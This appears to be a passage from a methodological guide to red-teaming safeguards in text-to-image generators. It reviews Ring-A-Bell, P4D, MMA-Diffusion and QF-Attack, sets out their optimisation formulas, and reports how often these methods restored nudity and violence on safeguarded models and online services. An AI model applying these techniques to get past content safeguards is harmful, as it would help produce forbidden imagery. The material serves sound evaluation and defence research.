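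Published comparisons often rest on samples of this size. Hsu and colleagues used 95 prompts for nudity. With one setting of Ring-A-Bell, 34 succeeded on ESD and 40 on SLD-Max. The confidence intervals, 27% to 46% and 33% to 52%, overlap, so these totals are poor evidence that ESD is safer than SLD-Max.

Because both models received the same prompts, comparing results prompt by prompt is more informative than comparing totals. If 6 prompts succeeded only on SLD-Max and none only on ESD, a split that uneven would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If 20 succeeded only on SLD-Max and 14 only on ESD, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, which is another reason to keep the result for each prompt.

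In this calculation, n is the number of prompts, not images, because images from one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Ten images from each of 100 prompts are therefore not 1,000 independent observations. The interval also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of some larger group, such as all the I2P prompts in one category. It doesn't account for detector errors or the chance that real users write quite different prompts.

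### Control models and control prompts

A low success rate can mean that the safeguard works or that the prompts are weak. To find out which, the tester runs the same prompts on a model without the safeguard. Hsu and colleagues did this with 95 prompts from I2P, chosen because each was supposed to produce nudity more than half the time. Only 50 succeeded on ordinary Stable Diffusion, so the 12 that succeeded on ESD before any rewording should be compared with 50 rather than 95.

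The same control can show that a safeguard has no effect. On a model treated with another removal method, Concept Ablation, 56 of the original prompts succeeded, slightly more than on the unprotected model.

A tester can use a control model to discard weak prompts before the target is known. Chin and colleagues wanted to turn failed prompts into successful ones, so they kept only prompts that succeeded on an unprotected model and failed on the safeguarded one. Of 854 prompts for nudity, this left 361 when the safeguarded model was ESD and 112 when it was SLD-Strong. A model-agnostic test can't select prompts by whether they fail on the safeguarded model, because that requires the target's outputs.

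The right control for a closed service would be the same generator with its safeguards off, but only the provider can supply that. An open model can stand in for it and show that the prompts work on some generator, though not that the target can draw what they describe. A generator that can't draw legible text, for example, will seem very safe on logos. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older models scored lower on drug scenes, thefts and logos partly because they are worse at following complicated instructions.

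Testers also need harmless prompts, because a service that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. In their 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues list several sources, including the captions of the MSCOCO photo collection and DiffusionDB, which holds 14 million Stable Diffusion images with real users' prompts. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) pairs three sets of unsafe prompts with one harmless set to check whether a defence damages ordinary pictures. This damage can be large. MACE, a removal method that did well in almost every risk category of T2I-RiskyPrompt, lowered a standard score for how well images match their prompts from 30.97 to 25.08.

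The control prompts should include more than ordinary captions, because a crude safeguard may have no effect on a photo of a kitchen but still ruin pictures that resemble the forbidden ones. Most benchmarks contain only risky prompts, according to *InGuard*. Six-CD adds plain captions from the web and copies of its risky prompts with the unwanted concept deleted, but neither group is aimed at cases close to the boundary of what is forbidden. For a model that should no longer imitate Van Gogh's style, good boundary prompts would be a vase of sunflowers, a harbour by Monet, and a photograph of a museum in Amsterdam, all of which the model should still generate correctly.

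Harmless prompts also help to measure the detector. Any Van Gogh that it reports in the museum photographs is probably a false alarm.

### The pass threshold and the prompts held back

The pass rule should account for the uncertainty, so it should specify the number of prompts as well as a threshold. Suppose the tester requires the upper end of the 95% interval to be below 5%. With 100 prompts, the target passes only if none succeeds, since one success puts the upper end at 5.4%. With 300 prompts, it can pass with up to 7 successes.

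Each harm category needs its own threshold. PixArt-alpha, one of the models Zhang and colleagues tested, produced explicit pornography for 21% of the relevant prompts but weapons and conflict for 93%. A combined figure would depend largely on how many prompts of each kind the set contained. A blocked request produces no forbidden image, so it is not a successful attack, but the tester should count it separately from safe images and count technical errors separately from both.

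The acceptable level of failure depends partly on who uses the target, which may not be known yet. The tester can write two pass rules in advance, such as a strict one for services open to children and a looser one for services aimed at adult artists, and apply whichever fits.

When the tester splits the set to save some prompts for later rounds, close variants of a prompt should stay in the same part. Otherwise the provider may already have seen a near-copy of a saved prompt before it is used. Outside tools can also leak the set. T2I-RiskyPrompt used GPT-4o to polish its public prompts, but a tester who did the same with secret prompts would be sending them to OpenAI, which may turn out to be the target's developer.

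Secrecy makes it harder to prove that the tester didn't change the prompts or the rules afterwards. To address this, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the files before the target is named. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it reveals nothing useful about them. When the tester releases the files, anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches.

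## Computing test prompts from a text encoder: the Ring-A-Bell method

Prompts from users, competitions and benchmarks cover only wordings that someone has already thought of. A tester can also compute prompts using a text encoder and no image generator, as Ring-A-Bell does. Hsu and colleagues reasoned that a safeguard usually blocks the words that name a concept or breaks their link to it, but may leave less obvious links between text and picture intact. They designed the method to find prompts that use those remaining links.

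The Ring-A-Bell paper first presents a version for testers who have the target model's weights. This version adjusts a prompt until the safeguarded model's noise estimates match those of an unprotected model, and the paper describes P4D as a special case of it. The tester needs both models, and their architectures must be similar for the comparison to be meaningful. The Ring-A-Bell method compares encoded text instead of noise estimates, so the tester can do all the computing before knowing the target.

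### From paired sentences to a prompt

The method begins with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. For Van Gogh's style, Hsu and colleagues had ChatGPT write short descriptions of landscapes, then made a second copy of each with a phrase naming the style. The tester encodes both halves of every pair, subtracts one from the other, and averages the results:

c = average of [ f(with) − f(without) ]

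Here f is the text encoder, and c is a direction representing the concept. Both prompts in a pair describe the same landscape, so subtracting their embeddings removes most of the landscape and leaves the style.

A real encoding is a long list of numbers, but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose three pairs give the differences (2, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 1). Their average, (2, 1), is the direction for Van Gogh's style.

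Next, the tester takes an ordinary prompt P and adds a multiple of this direction to its encoding:

goal = f(P) + η × c

The factor η sets how much of the concept vector is added to the prompt's encoding. If a prompt about a harbour encodes to (0, 1), the concept vector is (2, 1) and η is 0.9, the goal is (0 + 0.9 × 2, 1 + 0.9 × 1) = (1.8, 1.9).

The goal is a list of numbers, and a text-to-image service accepts only text. So the tester searches for a prompt Q, made of K tokens, whose encoding lies as close to the goal as possible:

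minimise ‖f(Q) − goal‖² over all prompts Q of K tokens

Suppose three candidate prompts encode to (1.5, 2.0), (2.0, 1.0) and (0, 2.0). Their squared distances from the goal are 0.10, 0.85 and 3.25, so the search ranks the first candidate highest.

There are too many combinations of 16 or more tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands to try them all, so Hsu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. It starts from 200 random prompts, favours those nearest the goal, combines parts of them and changes some tokens at random. After 3,000 generations the result is usually a string of word fragments, not a sentence. Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* that such garbled prompts are easy to notice. They are also unlike anything an ordinary user would type, so a success shows that the model can still draw the concept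 but is little evidence of how often customers will come across it.

A test prompt can fail because of problems with the pairs or the search, even when no safeguard is involved. If every pair describes a landscape, the direction may partly represent "painted landscape" and work less well on a prompt about a portrait. The search may also stop far from its goal. A tester can reduce the first problem by varying the scenes in the pairs, and can detect the second by saving the final distance for each prompt, since a prompt that ended far away was probably weak from the start.

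For Van Gogh's style, Hsu and colleagues used K = 38 and η = 0.9. Their pictures show the style returning on models from which ESD, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not should have removed it. They also show cars returning on ESD, with η = 3.5. They give no success rate for either concept, so these examples show that the method can work on harmless subjects but not how often.

The best η evidently depends on the concept. Hsu and colleagues used 3 for their main nudity test and 5.5 for violence, many times the value for Van Gogh. This may be partly because the direction's length depends on the pairs, so the same η can produce a much larger shift for one concept than for another.

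### QF-Attack, an earlier method with the opposite aim

*A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) had already used the idea of subtracting the encodings of paired sentences to make things disappear from pictures. Its method, QF-Attack, works only on the text encoder, so it needs no queries to the generator, whereas an earlier attack needed 10,000 for each prompt. QF-Attack adds five characters to a prompt, chosen to make the new encoding as different as possible from the original.

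A targeted version is meant to remove one thing, such as a bicycle, and leave the brick wall behind it. Zhuang and colleagues wrote ten sentences that included the unwanted object and ten copies without it. They kept only the positions in the encoding where the difference between the two versions had the same sign in all ten pairs, as their threshold of 0.9 required. In the two-number example above, both numbers rise in every pair, so this rule keeps both but discards the fact that the first rises twice as far on average. Ring-A-Bell keeps that information because it uses the sizes of the differences as well as their signs.

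Zhuang and colleagues tested QF-Attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 prompts and 10 images per prompt. The images' average score for matching the original text was 0.277 without an attack, 0.271 with five random characters and 0.203 with the best search method. Random characters made almost no difference, so the search must have caused most of the drop. However, a lower score does not show that the model produced forbidden images, and the experiment involved no safeguards.

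To use QF-Attack as a baseline, Hsu and colleagues had to reverse its purpose by making it remove the opposite of the forbidden concept, in the hope that the concept would then appear. They also kept its limit of five added characters, while Ring-A-Bell could choose all 16 or 77 tokens of a new prompt. Beating QF-Attack is therefore weak evidence that the details of Ring-A-Bell's design matter. The comparison with the original prompts is more informative.

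### Results on models with removed concepts

Hsu and colleagues selected 95 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts from I2P and computed one new prompt from each. The violence prompts were those that I2P labels as harmful and for which over half of the images were inappropriate but less than half showed nudity. They generated one image from each new prompt and ran the tests with and without the image filter that comes with Stable Diffusion.

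They also reported a "union" of three settings, for which they computed three prompts from each original and counted a success if any of them worked. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Concept and prompts | Unprotected model | ESD | ESD with filter | SLD-Max | SLD-Max with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, original prompts | 52.63 | 12.63 | 5.26 | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| Nudity, QF-Attack | 51.58 | 6.32 | 4.21 | 9.47 | 2.11 |
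| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 93.68 | 35.79 | 9.47 | 42.11 | 7.37 |
| Nudity, union of three settings | 97.89 | 55.79 | 22.11 | 57.89 | 15.79 |
| Violence, original prompts | 60.4 | 42.4 | 39.2 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| Violence, QF-Attack | 62.0 | 56.0 | 53.6 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Violence, Ring-A-Bell | 96.4 | 54.0 | 49.2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Violence, union of three settings | 99.6 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 40.4 | 38.4 |

The largest change is for nudity on SLD-Max, where 2 of the original prompts succeeded, compared with 40 of the computed ones. A tester who had used only the I2P prompts would have concluded that SLD-Max had almost solved the problem. On ESD, the number of successful prompts rose from 12 to 34.

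For violence on SLD-Max, the number of successes rose only from 40 to 48 out of 250. The 95% intervals for the success rates overlap (12% to 21% and 15% to 25%), so the totals alone don't show that Ring-A-Bell helped. Hsu and colleagues say Ring-A-Bell raises the success rate by more than 30% for most removal methods. In percentage points, this is true of six of the seven safeguarded models for nudity, but only three for violence.

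Ring-A-Bell also raised the number of successes on the unprotected model, from 50 to 89 for nudity and from 151 to 241 for violence. The computed prompts are therefore stronger in general, so the increases on the safeguarded model don't by themselves show that the prompts are better at getting round a safeguard. One way to allow for this is to divide the successes on the safeguarded model by those on the unprotected one.

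| Concept and safeguard | Original prompts | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ESD | 12 / 50 = 24% | 34 / 89 = 38% |
| Nudity, SLD-Max | 2 / 50 = 4% | 40 / 89 = 45% |
| Violence, ESD | 106 / 151 = 70% | 135 / 241 = 56% |
| Violence, SLD-Max | 40 / 151 = 26% | 48 / 241 = 20% |
| Violence, negative prompt | 70 / 151 = 46% | 200 / 241 = 83% |

These are ratios of totals, not transfer rates, because the paper doesn't report which prompts succeeded on both models. Even so, the nudity prompts clearly had an effect that ESD and SLD-Max were bad at blocking. The violence prompts may simply have been more violent, and the safeguards on ESD and SLD-Max stopped a larger share of them than before. Only the model with a negative prompt became much weaker by this measure.

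The image filter caught most of the nudity. It cut Ring-A-Bell's successes from 34 to 9 on ESD and from 40 to 7 on SLD-Max. It made little difference for violence. *MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes the filter as comparing each image with a stored set of pornographic concepts, so this is unsurprising, and the "with filter" rows for violence don't measure a filter built for violence.

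The union results are high partly because the tester gets three tries, compared with one for the original prompts. With three tries each, up to about 33% of the original prompts might have succeeded on ESD, so comparing 55.79% with 12.63% overstates Ring-A-Bell's advantage. A fairer comparison would generate three images from each original prompt.

QF-Attack did poorly on nudity, and on ESD it did worse than the original prompts. For violence on ESD, however, it had 140 successes, slightly more than the 135 for Ring-A-Bell with a single setting. This is surprising because QF-Attack can add only five characters to a prompt, and it is another reason to doubt that Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts had much specific effect on ESD.

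Cao and colleagues later repeated the nudity test with 95 I2P prompts and 30 images per prompt. Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 31.05% of all images for ESD, 44.88% for SLD-Max and 72.46% for SLD-Strong, compared with 35.79%, 42.11% and 61.05% in the original paper. Their detection rule was slightly different because it also counted exposed buttocks. Cao and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had no reason to overstate Ring-A-Bell's success, so the similar numbers are good evidence that the original nudity results weren't an accident of using a single image per prompt.

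For violence, however, Cao and colleagues found that Ring-A-Bell succeeded on SLD-Strong in only 3.56% of images, against 50% in the original test. They used 30 prompts written by GPT-4o instead of I2P prompts, and gave SLD the keywords from which GPT-4o had written them, so the safeguard had an unusually good description of what to avoid. The two figures don't establish how well the method works for violence in general, but they show that its success depends heavily on the starting prompts and the safeguard's settings.

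### Choosing the length, the strength and the pairs

The tester must choose K, η and the number of pairs before knowing the target. Hsu and colleagues varied each and found that prompt length mattered a good deal. The table gives their percentage success rates for nudity, with η = 3 and no image filter.

| K (tokens) | Unprotected model | ESD | SLD-Max | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 87.37 | 14.74 | 21.05 | 37.89 |
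| 16 | 93.68 | 35.79 | 42.11 | 34.74 |
| 38 | 87.37 | 29.47 | 32.63 | 28.42 |
| 77 | 85.26 | 20.00 | 23.16 | 17.89 |

For nudity, longer prompts did not work better, although they give the search more freedom. This may be because the space of possible prompts grows faster than the algorithm can explore it. For violence, prompts of 77 tokens, the most the encoder can handle, worked best on ESD and on the unprotected model.

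Changing η had less effect. With 38 tokens, the success rate for nudity on ESD was 31.58% at η = 2, 24.21% at 2.5, 29.47% at 3 and 28.42% at 3.5. These results differ by only a few prompts out of 95. For violence, success on the unprotected model rose from 93.6% at η = 4 to 96.4% at η = 5 and then stayed there.

More pairs didn't always help, although Hsu and colleagues conclude that they do. Going from 10 pairs to 50 raised the success rate for nudity on ESD from 25.26% to 35.79%. For violence, the rate was 57.2% with 10 pairs, 66% with 20 and 54% with 30. The first 20 pairs were all about blood, and the last 10 added guns and robbery. Hsu and colleagues explain that Q16, the detector for violence, recognises blood easily. The broader direction from 30 pairs may therefore represent violence better but still score lower.

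They also replaced the genetic algorithm with PeZ, a search method that uses the encoder's gradients. For nudity, this lowered the success rate on ESD from 35.79% to 11.58% but raised it on the model with a negative prompt from 34.74% to 56.84%. Neither method is best for every safeguard, so a low success rate may be due to the search method as much as to the target model.

All these experiments ran on the safeguarded models. A tester who chose the best row for ESD and then reported it as the result for ESD would have used results from the target to design the test, which would no longer be model-agnostic. The tester could have avoided this by choosing the token lengths on ordinary Stable Diffusion, where 16 tokens for nudity and 77 for violence were also best. Choosing the number of pairs the same way would have given 20 for violence instead of the 30 that Hsu and colleagues used in their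 main test.

### What happened on the online services

Hsu and colleagues claim in the Ring-A-Bell abstract that their whole evaluation "can be prepared in advance". This was true for the safeguarded versions of Stable Diffusion but not for the commercial services.

In September 2023, Hsu and colleagues tried some of the same prompts on Midjourney, DALL·E 2, Runway's Gen-2, and Stability AI's hosted version of SDXL. The first three blocked nearly all the nudity prompts until the researchers edited them by hand. The paper reports the average number of token changes a prompt needed before the service produced the concept.

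| Service | Changes per nudity prompt | Changes per violence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 36.75 | 5.25 |
| DALL·E 2 | 44.5 | 35.5 |
| Gen-2 | 33.5 | 4.5 |
| Hosted SDXL | 1.33 | 0 |

These averages don't measure success rates, because a prompt that never worked has no number of changes to report. A service on which one prompt in ten eventually worked could have the same average as one on which every prompt did. The paper doesn't say how many prompts the researchers tried, but every average above zero ends in .25, .33, .5 or .75, which suggests that each comes from only three or four prompts. The nudity prompts had 16 tokens, so an average of 36.75 can't simply be the number of tokens replaced.

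The figures still show roughly how the services differed. DALL·E 2 needed many changes for both concepts, while Midjourney and Gen-2 needed far fewer for violence. Hsu and colleagues attribute this partly to OpenAI removing adult content from DALL·E 2's training data and checking both prompts and images. The violence prompts worked unchanged on the hosted SDXL model, the only service in the table where any of the prepared prompts did.

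One small experiment suggests that computing the prompt helped. On DALL·E 2, hand edits to an original prompt failed in all five tries. Edits to a computed version of it succeeded in either three or all five of five tries, depending on the edits. The experiment covers only one prompt and measures the combined effect of preparation and adaptation.

Cao and colleagues later tested Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts without the editing. They attached several filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran the prompts on each combination. With a list of banned words, 0.74% of the images were successes. With a text classifier, 1.02% were, and with GuardT2I, a more elaborate prompt filter, none of 2,850 attempts succeeded. A classifier that checked only the finished images let through 79.54%. On DALL·E 3, 2 of 300 attempts succeeded, with 30 tries for each of 10 prompts.

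The formulas above help explain these results. The search may use any token in the vocabulary, including words that name the concept, and it does not reward prompts for looking harmless. The method tests whether a generator can still produce a concept, but a prompt filter can block the test prompts before they reach the generator.

A tester who wants to know what customers can get should first send every computed prompt unchanged, because a block is a valid result. If the tester then edits the blocked prompts, those results belong in a separate adaptive test with a fixed limit on the number of attempts. The first test may produce almost no successes. That would be accurate for a filter that recognises garbled text, but it would not show how the filter handles a fluent request.

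Computed prompts also depend on the exact tokens that reach the encoder. Some current services first have a language model rewrite the request, which is likely to turn a string of fragments into an ordinary sentence or remove it. Either change would keep the encoder from producing the encoding that the tester worked out.

### MMA-Diffusion and the difference between matching and exaggerating

Yang and colleagues built a method that also computes prompts from a text encoder but has a different goal. The tester writes a plain request for the forbidden picture. MMA-Diffusion then searches for other text with nearly the same encoding:

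maximise cos( f(request), f(Q) )

The cosine is 1 when two encodings point in the same direction. The search uses the encoder's gradients to choose better tokens, and it excludes a list of sensitive words. A second part of the method, for image editing, makes small changes to an uploaded picture so that the image filter does not flag the result.

The tests used 1,000 captions for adult images. Yang and colleagues computed the prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, generated four images from each, and counted a prompt as a success if any image was explicit and the prompt passed a simple filter. The success rate, averaged over three image detectors, was 83.37% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 76.73% on SLD-Medium and 73.70% on SDXL. Prompts from I2P reached 61.27%, 33.44% and 7.29% on the same models. With ten queries, MMA-Diffusion succeeded 83.33% of the time on Midjourney and 90% on Leonardo.Ai, according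 to human judges. As Yang and colleagues describe these attacks, the attacker can adapt to the service's reactions, so the last two figures may partly reflect that adaptation rather than the prepared prompts alone.

Yang and colleagues criticise Ring-A-Bell for giving little control over the image's details. The criticism is fair, since Ring-A-Bell adds a general concept to a prompt, while MMA-Diffusion targets one particular scene. This difference also affects which safeguards each method can test.

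Suppose MMA-Diffusion found text with exactly the same encoding as "a harbour in Van Gogh's style". The denoising network in ESD would receive the same input as for the plain request, so it would remove the style as it was trained to. An exact match can get past a prompt filter, but it gives no advantage against concept removal. Ring-A-Bell instead aims for an encoding in which the concept may be stronger than any ordinary sentence makes it. Training for concept removal may not have covered such an encoding.

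Cao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They used only the text part of MMA-Diffusion, which did better than Ring-A-Bell against the list of banned words (19.86% to 0.74%) but worse against ESD (11.16% to 31.05%) and SLD-Strong (24.49% to 72.46%). Both methods stayed below 1% against AdvUnlearn, a removal method that includes training on adversarial prompts. A prepared set of prompts from only one method would rank these safeguards differently from a set from the other.

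### Does a shared encoder count as access to the target?

Hsu and colleagues computed their prompts with the text encoder from ViT-L/14, a version of CLIP. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the same encoder, as Zhuang and colleagues note. ESD changes the denoising network, and SLD and negative prompts change the sampling, so none of the three changes the encoder. For these targets, the tester's supposedly independent encoder was therefore also part of the model under test.

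Researchers disagree about what to call such a method, as three papers show: *ART* (2024), which introduces an automatic red-teaming system; *DiffZOO* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which describes an attack based entirely on queries; and *TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a removal method.

| Source | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Model-agnostic | Not labelled | Needs only a text encoder |
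| Yang and colleagues | Not labelled | White-box on Stable Diffusion 1.5, black-box on SDXL and SLD | Depends on where the attacker uses the prompts |
| *ART* | Not labelled | Not model-agnostic | Needs gradients from the image model, directly or indirectly |
| Dang and colleagues | Black-box, but not strictly | White-box | CLIP is part of the target in Ring-A-Bell's case |
| Chen and colleagues | Model-agnostic | Model-agnostic | Both need only an open CLIP encoder |
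| Cao and colleagues | Grey-box in the introduction, black-box in the results | White-box | Encoder access counts as partial access in one place but not in the other |

Some of the confusion comes from MMA-Diffusion having two parts. The part that alters an uploaded picture is white-box because it needs gradients from the generator and its filter. The part that computes prompts needs only the encoder, as Ring-A-Bell does. Cao and colleagues used only the prompt part, but listed it as white-box and Ring-A-Bell as black-box. A reader of their results could easily think that MMA-Diffusion had more access, when both methods used only an encoder.

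Dang and colleagues say that an attack computed from CLIP isn't strictly black-box when the target uses CLIP, and that it becomes a transfer attack when the target uses another kind of encoder. In their 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues likewise have a separate category for attacks that use an open surrogate model to write prompts for a black-box target. The right label therefore depends on both the method and the target. Ring-A-Bell's procedure is model-agnostic because the tester can finish it without knowing the target, but the 2023 test on ESD and SLD was not fully model-agnostic, because the prompts came from the target's own encoder.

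The tester gained nothing from knowing the target, since CLIP was the obvious choice. Using it is a realistic advantage, because real attackers can download CLIP too. Hsu and colleagues note in an appendix that the removal models use different versions of the CLIP encoder, but they don't say which model uses which. Still, an evaluator who reads 42.11% on SLD-Max as a forecast for an unknown target is assuming that the target will share the encoder, or that a different one won't matter much.

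There is some evidence that Ring-A-Bell prompts can work on a model with a different CLIP encoder. Cao and colleagues found nudity in 73.72% of the images that Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has such an encoder, made from these prompts. Hsu and colleagues say that their method also works with general text encoders, but their main experiments use only ViT-L/14. Later research has often started from a CLIP encoder too. *CAHS-Attack* (2025), for instance, assumes that the attacker has the CLIP encoder but not the weights or gradients of Stable Diffusion.

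Before the target is known, a tester can compute equal numbers of prompts from two or more encoders, such as CLIP and T5, and record which encoder produced each. Once the target is known, the tester marks each group as matched or unmatched to the target's encoder, or as unknown if the target is a closed service that doesn't publish its design. Suppose 40 of 100 matched prompts and 5 of 100 unmatched prompts bring back Van Gogh's style. The tester can then report a 40% success rate for an attacker who has the right encoder and 5% for one who guessed wrong, rather than a combined rate of 22.5% that applies to neither.

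## Measuring how well prompts transfer from one model to another

A tester who builds prompts on one model needs to know what share of them will still work on another. This share is the transfer rate for that pair of models. Studies of several models usually report transfer rates in a table, with the source models (where researchers found the prompts) along one side and the target models (where they tried them) along the other.

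### Reading a source-by-target table

Suppose a tester runs 200 prompts on three models that should no longer produce Van Gogh's style, trying to bring it back. The style returns for 80 prompts on model A, 50 on B and 20 on C. Forty prompts succeed on both A and B, 16 on both A and C, and 15 on both B and C.

| Source | Also succeeded on A | Also succeeded on B | Also succeeded on C |
|---|---|---|---|
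| A (80 prompts) | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| B (50 prompts) | 80% | 100% | 30% |
| C (20 prompts) | 80% | 75% | 100% |

Each row counts only the prompts that succeeded on its source model, so the entry for that model is always 100%. Including this entry in an average makes transfer look too high. For prompts from A, the average is 57% with it and 35% across the two other models alone.

The share of all prompts tried is a different number. Half of A's successful prompts also work on B, but that is only 40 of the 200 prompts, or 20%. B's own success rate is 25%, because another 10 prompts failed on A and succeeded on B. A tester who sends B the whole set should expect 25%, while one who first discards every prompt that failed on A should expect 50%. The figures are related by

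success rate on the target = s × t + (1 − s) × u

where s is the success rate on the source, t is the transfer rate, and u is the success rate on the target of prompts that failed on the source. Here, s is 0.40, t is 0.50 and u is 10 out of 120, or 0.083, which gives 0.25. If t and u were equal, success on A would tell the tester nothing about B. A transfer rate of 50% is impressive next to 8%, but it would mean little next to 45%.

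When all the models receive the same prompts, the transfer rates from A to B and from B to A have the same numerator, here 40. They differ only because more prompts succeed on A than on B. Prompts that succeed on a model where few do will therefore tend to have high transfer rates to easier models.

Calculating u requires sending every prompt to every model. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) did this with 1,184 prompts and seven generators, producing ten images per prompt on each generator, or 82,880 images in total. The researchers switched off external safety filters, so the results describe the generators, not the services customers use. Attack studies more often search for new prompts on each source model and test only the successful ones on other models, which is enough to calculate t but not u.

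### How P4D finds its prompts

P4D, which Chin and colleagues released in 2023 and published in 2024, is a good example because the paper reports transfer in detail. The method needs the weights of two generators, one with a safeguard and one without. It starts with a prompt P that produces the unwanted concept on the unsafeguarded model. The program generates that picture, adds noise to it, and has both networks estimate the noise. It then searches for a prompt Q that makes the safeguarded network's estimate match the other one:

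minimise ‖E(P) − E′(Q)‖²

Here E is the unsafeguarded network's estimate and E′ is the safeguarded network's estimate for the same noisy picture. If the estimates agree, denoising should produce similar pictures, so the concept should reappear.

Chin and colleagues tested two versions. P4D-N writes a new string of 16 tokens, and P4D-K keeps the original prompt and inserts a new token after every third one. A search took 20 to 30 minutes on two graphics cards.

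The search is white-box and adapts to the source model, but a test that runs the finished prompts on another model can still be model-agnostic, as with the Nibbler prompts.

P4D also works on harmless objects. On ESD, P4D-N brought back cars for 40% of the prompts and French horns for 63%. However, the French-horn prompts all had the same wording, so the 63% is the success rate for a single request tried with different starting noise. The transfer tables cover only nudity.

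### Where the P4D prompts worked

The table below gives the results for P4D-N. Each column covers the prompts that succeeded on one safeguarded model, and each row shows how many of them succeeded on another.

| Tested on | Found on ESD (196) | Found on SLD-Max (90) | Found on SLD-Strong (57) | Found on the negative-prompt model (63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100% | 17.78% | 19.30% | 41.27% |
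| SLD-Max | 94.90% | 100% | 71.93% | 71.43% |
| SLD-Strong | 96.94% | 83.33% | 100% | 71.43% |
| Negative-prompt model | 62.24% | 31.11% | 17.54% | 100% |
| Unprotected model | 81.12% | 55.56% | 47.37% | 90.48% |

The paper gives only percentages. The prompt counts in brackets are the smallest that fit those percentages, and they add up to 406, one more than the 405 different prompts that the appendix reports.

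These counts give the share of all searches whose prompts worked on the second model. Chin and colleagues ran 361 searches on ESD, which produced 196 successful prompts. Of those, 186 also succeeded on SLD-Max, so the transfer rate is 95%, but the share of all searches is 52%. In the other direction, 204 searches on SLD-Max produced 90 successful prompts, of which 16 worked on ESD, so the transfer rate is 18% and the share of all searches is 8%. The shares of all searches are minimums, because some prompts that failed on the source model might have worked on the other.

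The 196 successes on ESD probably include a few false alarms. They make up 54.3% of the 361 searches, but the paper's main results give a success rate of 50.65%. The difference matches the 6.7% of flagged results that people judged to be mistakes, so the transfer table seems to count successes using only the detector.

### Why the direction matters so much

Prompts found on ESD nearly always worked on both versions of SLD, but fewer than one in five prompts found on SLD worked on ESD. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since the 95% intervals are 91% to 97% for ESD to SLD-Max and 11% to 27% for SLD-Max to ESD.

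One reason is that ESD was harder to beat with ordinary wording than the two SLD settings. Of the nudity prompts that worked on unprotected Stable Diffusion, ESD stopped 361, SLD-Max 204 and SLD-Strong 112. Any prompt that succeeded on ESD had therefore already beaten the defense that stopped the most prompts.

The searches also differed. For the transfer tables, Chin and colleagues switched off SLD's steering while searching for prompts and switched it back on to test them. SLD doesn't change the model's weights, so the search in effect ran on ordinary Stable Diffusion, whereas a search on ESD had to find wording that worked despite altered weights. The SLD figures might have been different if the steering had stayed on during the search.

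The negative-prompt model is built on Stable Diffusion 2.0, while the others use version 1.4. The drop to a 62.24% success rate for ESD's prompts on this model may therefore come from the negative prompt, the different base model or both.

The low transfer rates to ESD, 18% or 19%, are also close to what random changes can achieve. As a control, Chin and colleagues shuffled or added words in blocked prompts without any search. These prompts succeeded 11% to 14% of the time on ESD and 23% to 28% on SLD-Max. Transfer rates to SLD-Max, at over 70%, are far above the control, but those to ESD aren't clearly better. The comparison is rough because the control prompts started from wording that the tested model had blocked.

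P4D-K gave a similar pattern with a smaller gap. Its prompts from ESD succeeded on SLD-Max 91.06% of the time, and those from SLD-Max succeeded on ESD 32.56% of the time, almost twice the rate for P4D-N. So the transfer rate depends on how the tester writes the prompts as well as on the two models.

In the bottom row of the table, only 27 of the 57 prompts found on SLD-Strong worked on the unprotected model, which ought to be the easiest target. Chin and colleagues tried ten new random seeds for each prompt on SLD-Strong, and an average of 9.8 produced a forbidden image, so the gap isn't due to lucky starting noise. They don't explain why so many of the prompts failed without the safeguard. A tester who screens prompts on an unprotected model could discard some that would have beaten a safeguard.

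The new seeds also provide a better baseline than the 100% entries. On ESD, an average of 7.4 out of ten seeds worked, so rerunning the prompts on ESD with one image per prompt would score about 74%. Rerunning the prompts on their source model with new seeds, and with the same number of images as on the targets, would show how much of an apparent loss comes from moving to another model.

### Prompts that worked on all four models

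Chin and colleagues then pooled the 405 different P4D-N prompts and tested them on all four safeguarded models. Of these prompts, 151 (37.28%) succeeded on every model. For P4D-K, the figure was 31.93%.

Most of the 151 prompts that worked on all four models were found on ESD. Only 16 of the prompts found on SLD-Max worked on ESD, so at most 16 of them can have worked on all four. The same reasoning gives a maximum of 10 for SLD-Strong and 26 for the negative-prompt model, which leaves at least 99 from ESD. ESD had supplied nearly half of the pool. If each model had supplied the same number of prompts, at most 35% could have worked on all four.

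The paper also gives the pool's success rate on each model, but these rates include prompts that researchers had found on that same model. Excluding those prompts changes the rate little for SLD but a lot for ESD.

| Tested on | Whole pool | Without prompts found on that model |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 61.23% | 53 of 210 = 25% |
| SLD-Max | 89.14% | 272 of 316 = 86% |
| SLD-Strong | 90.37% | 310 of 349 = 89% |
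| Negative-prompt model | 54.81% | 160 of 343 = 47% |

The 25% is a better guide than the 61% to how these prompts would do on a new model like ESD, because nobody would have searched for prompts on that model.

### Choosing the source before the target is known

Researchers studied transfer on image classifiers, programs that assign labels to pictures, before they studied it on image generators. In that work, an attacker makes small changes to a picture so that a classifier gives it the wrong label, then tries the altered picture on another classifier. Some of the lessons about measurement also apply to image generators.

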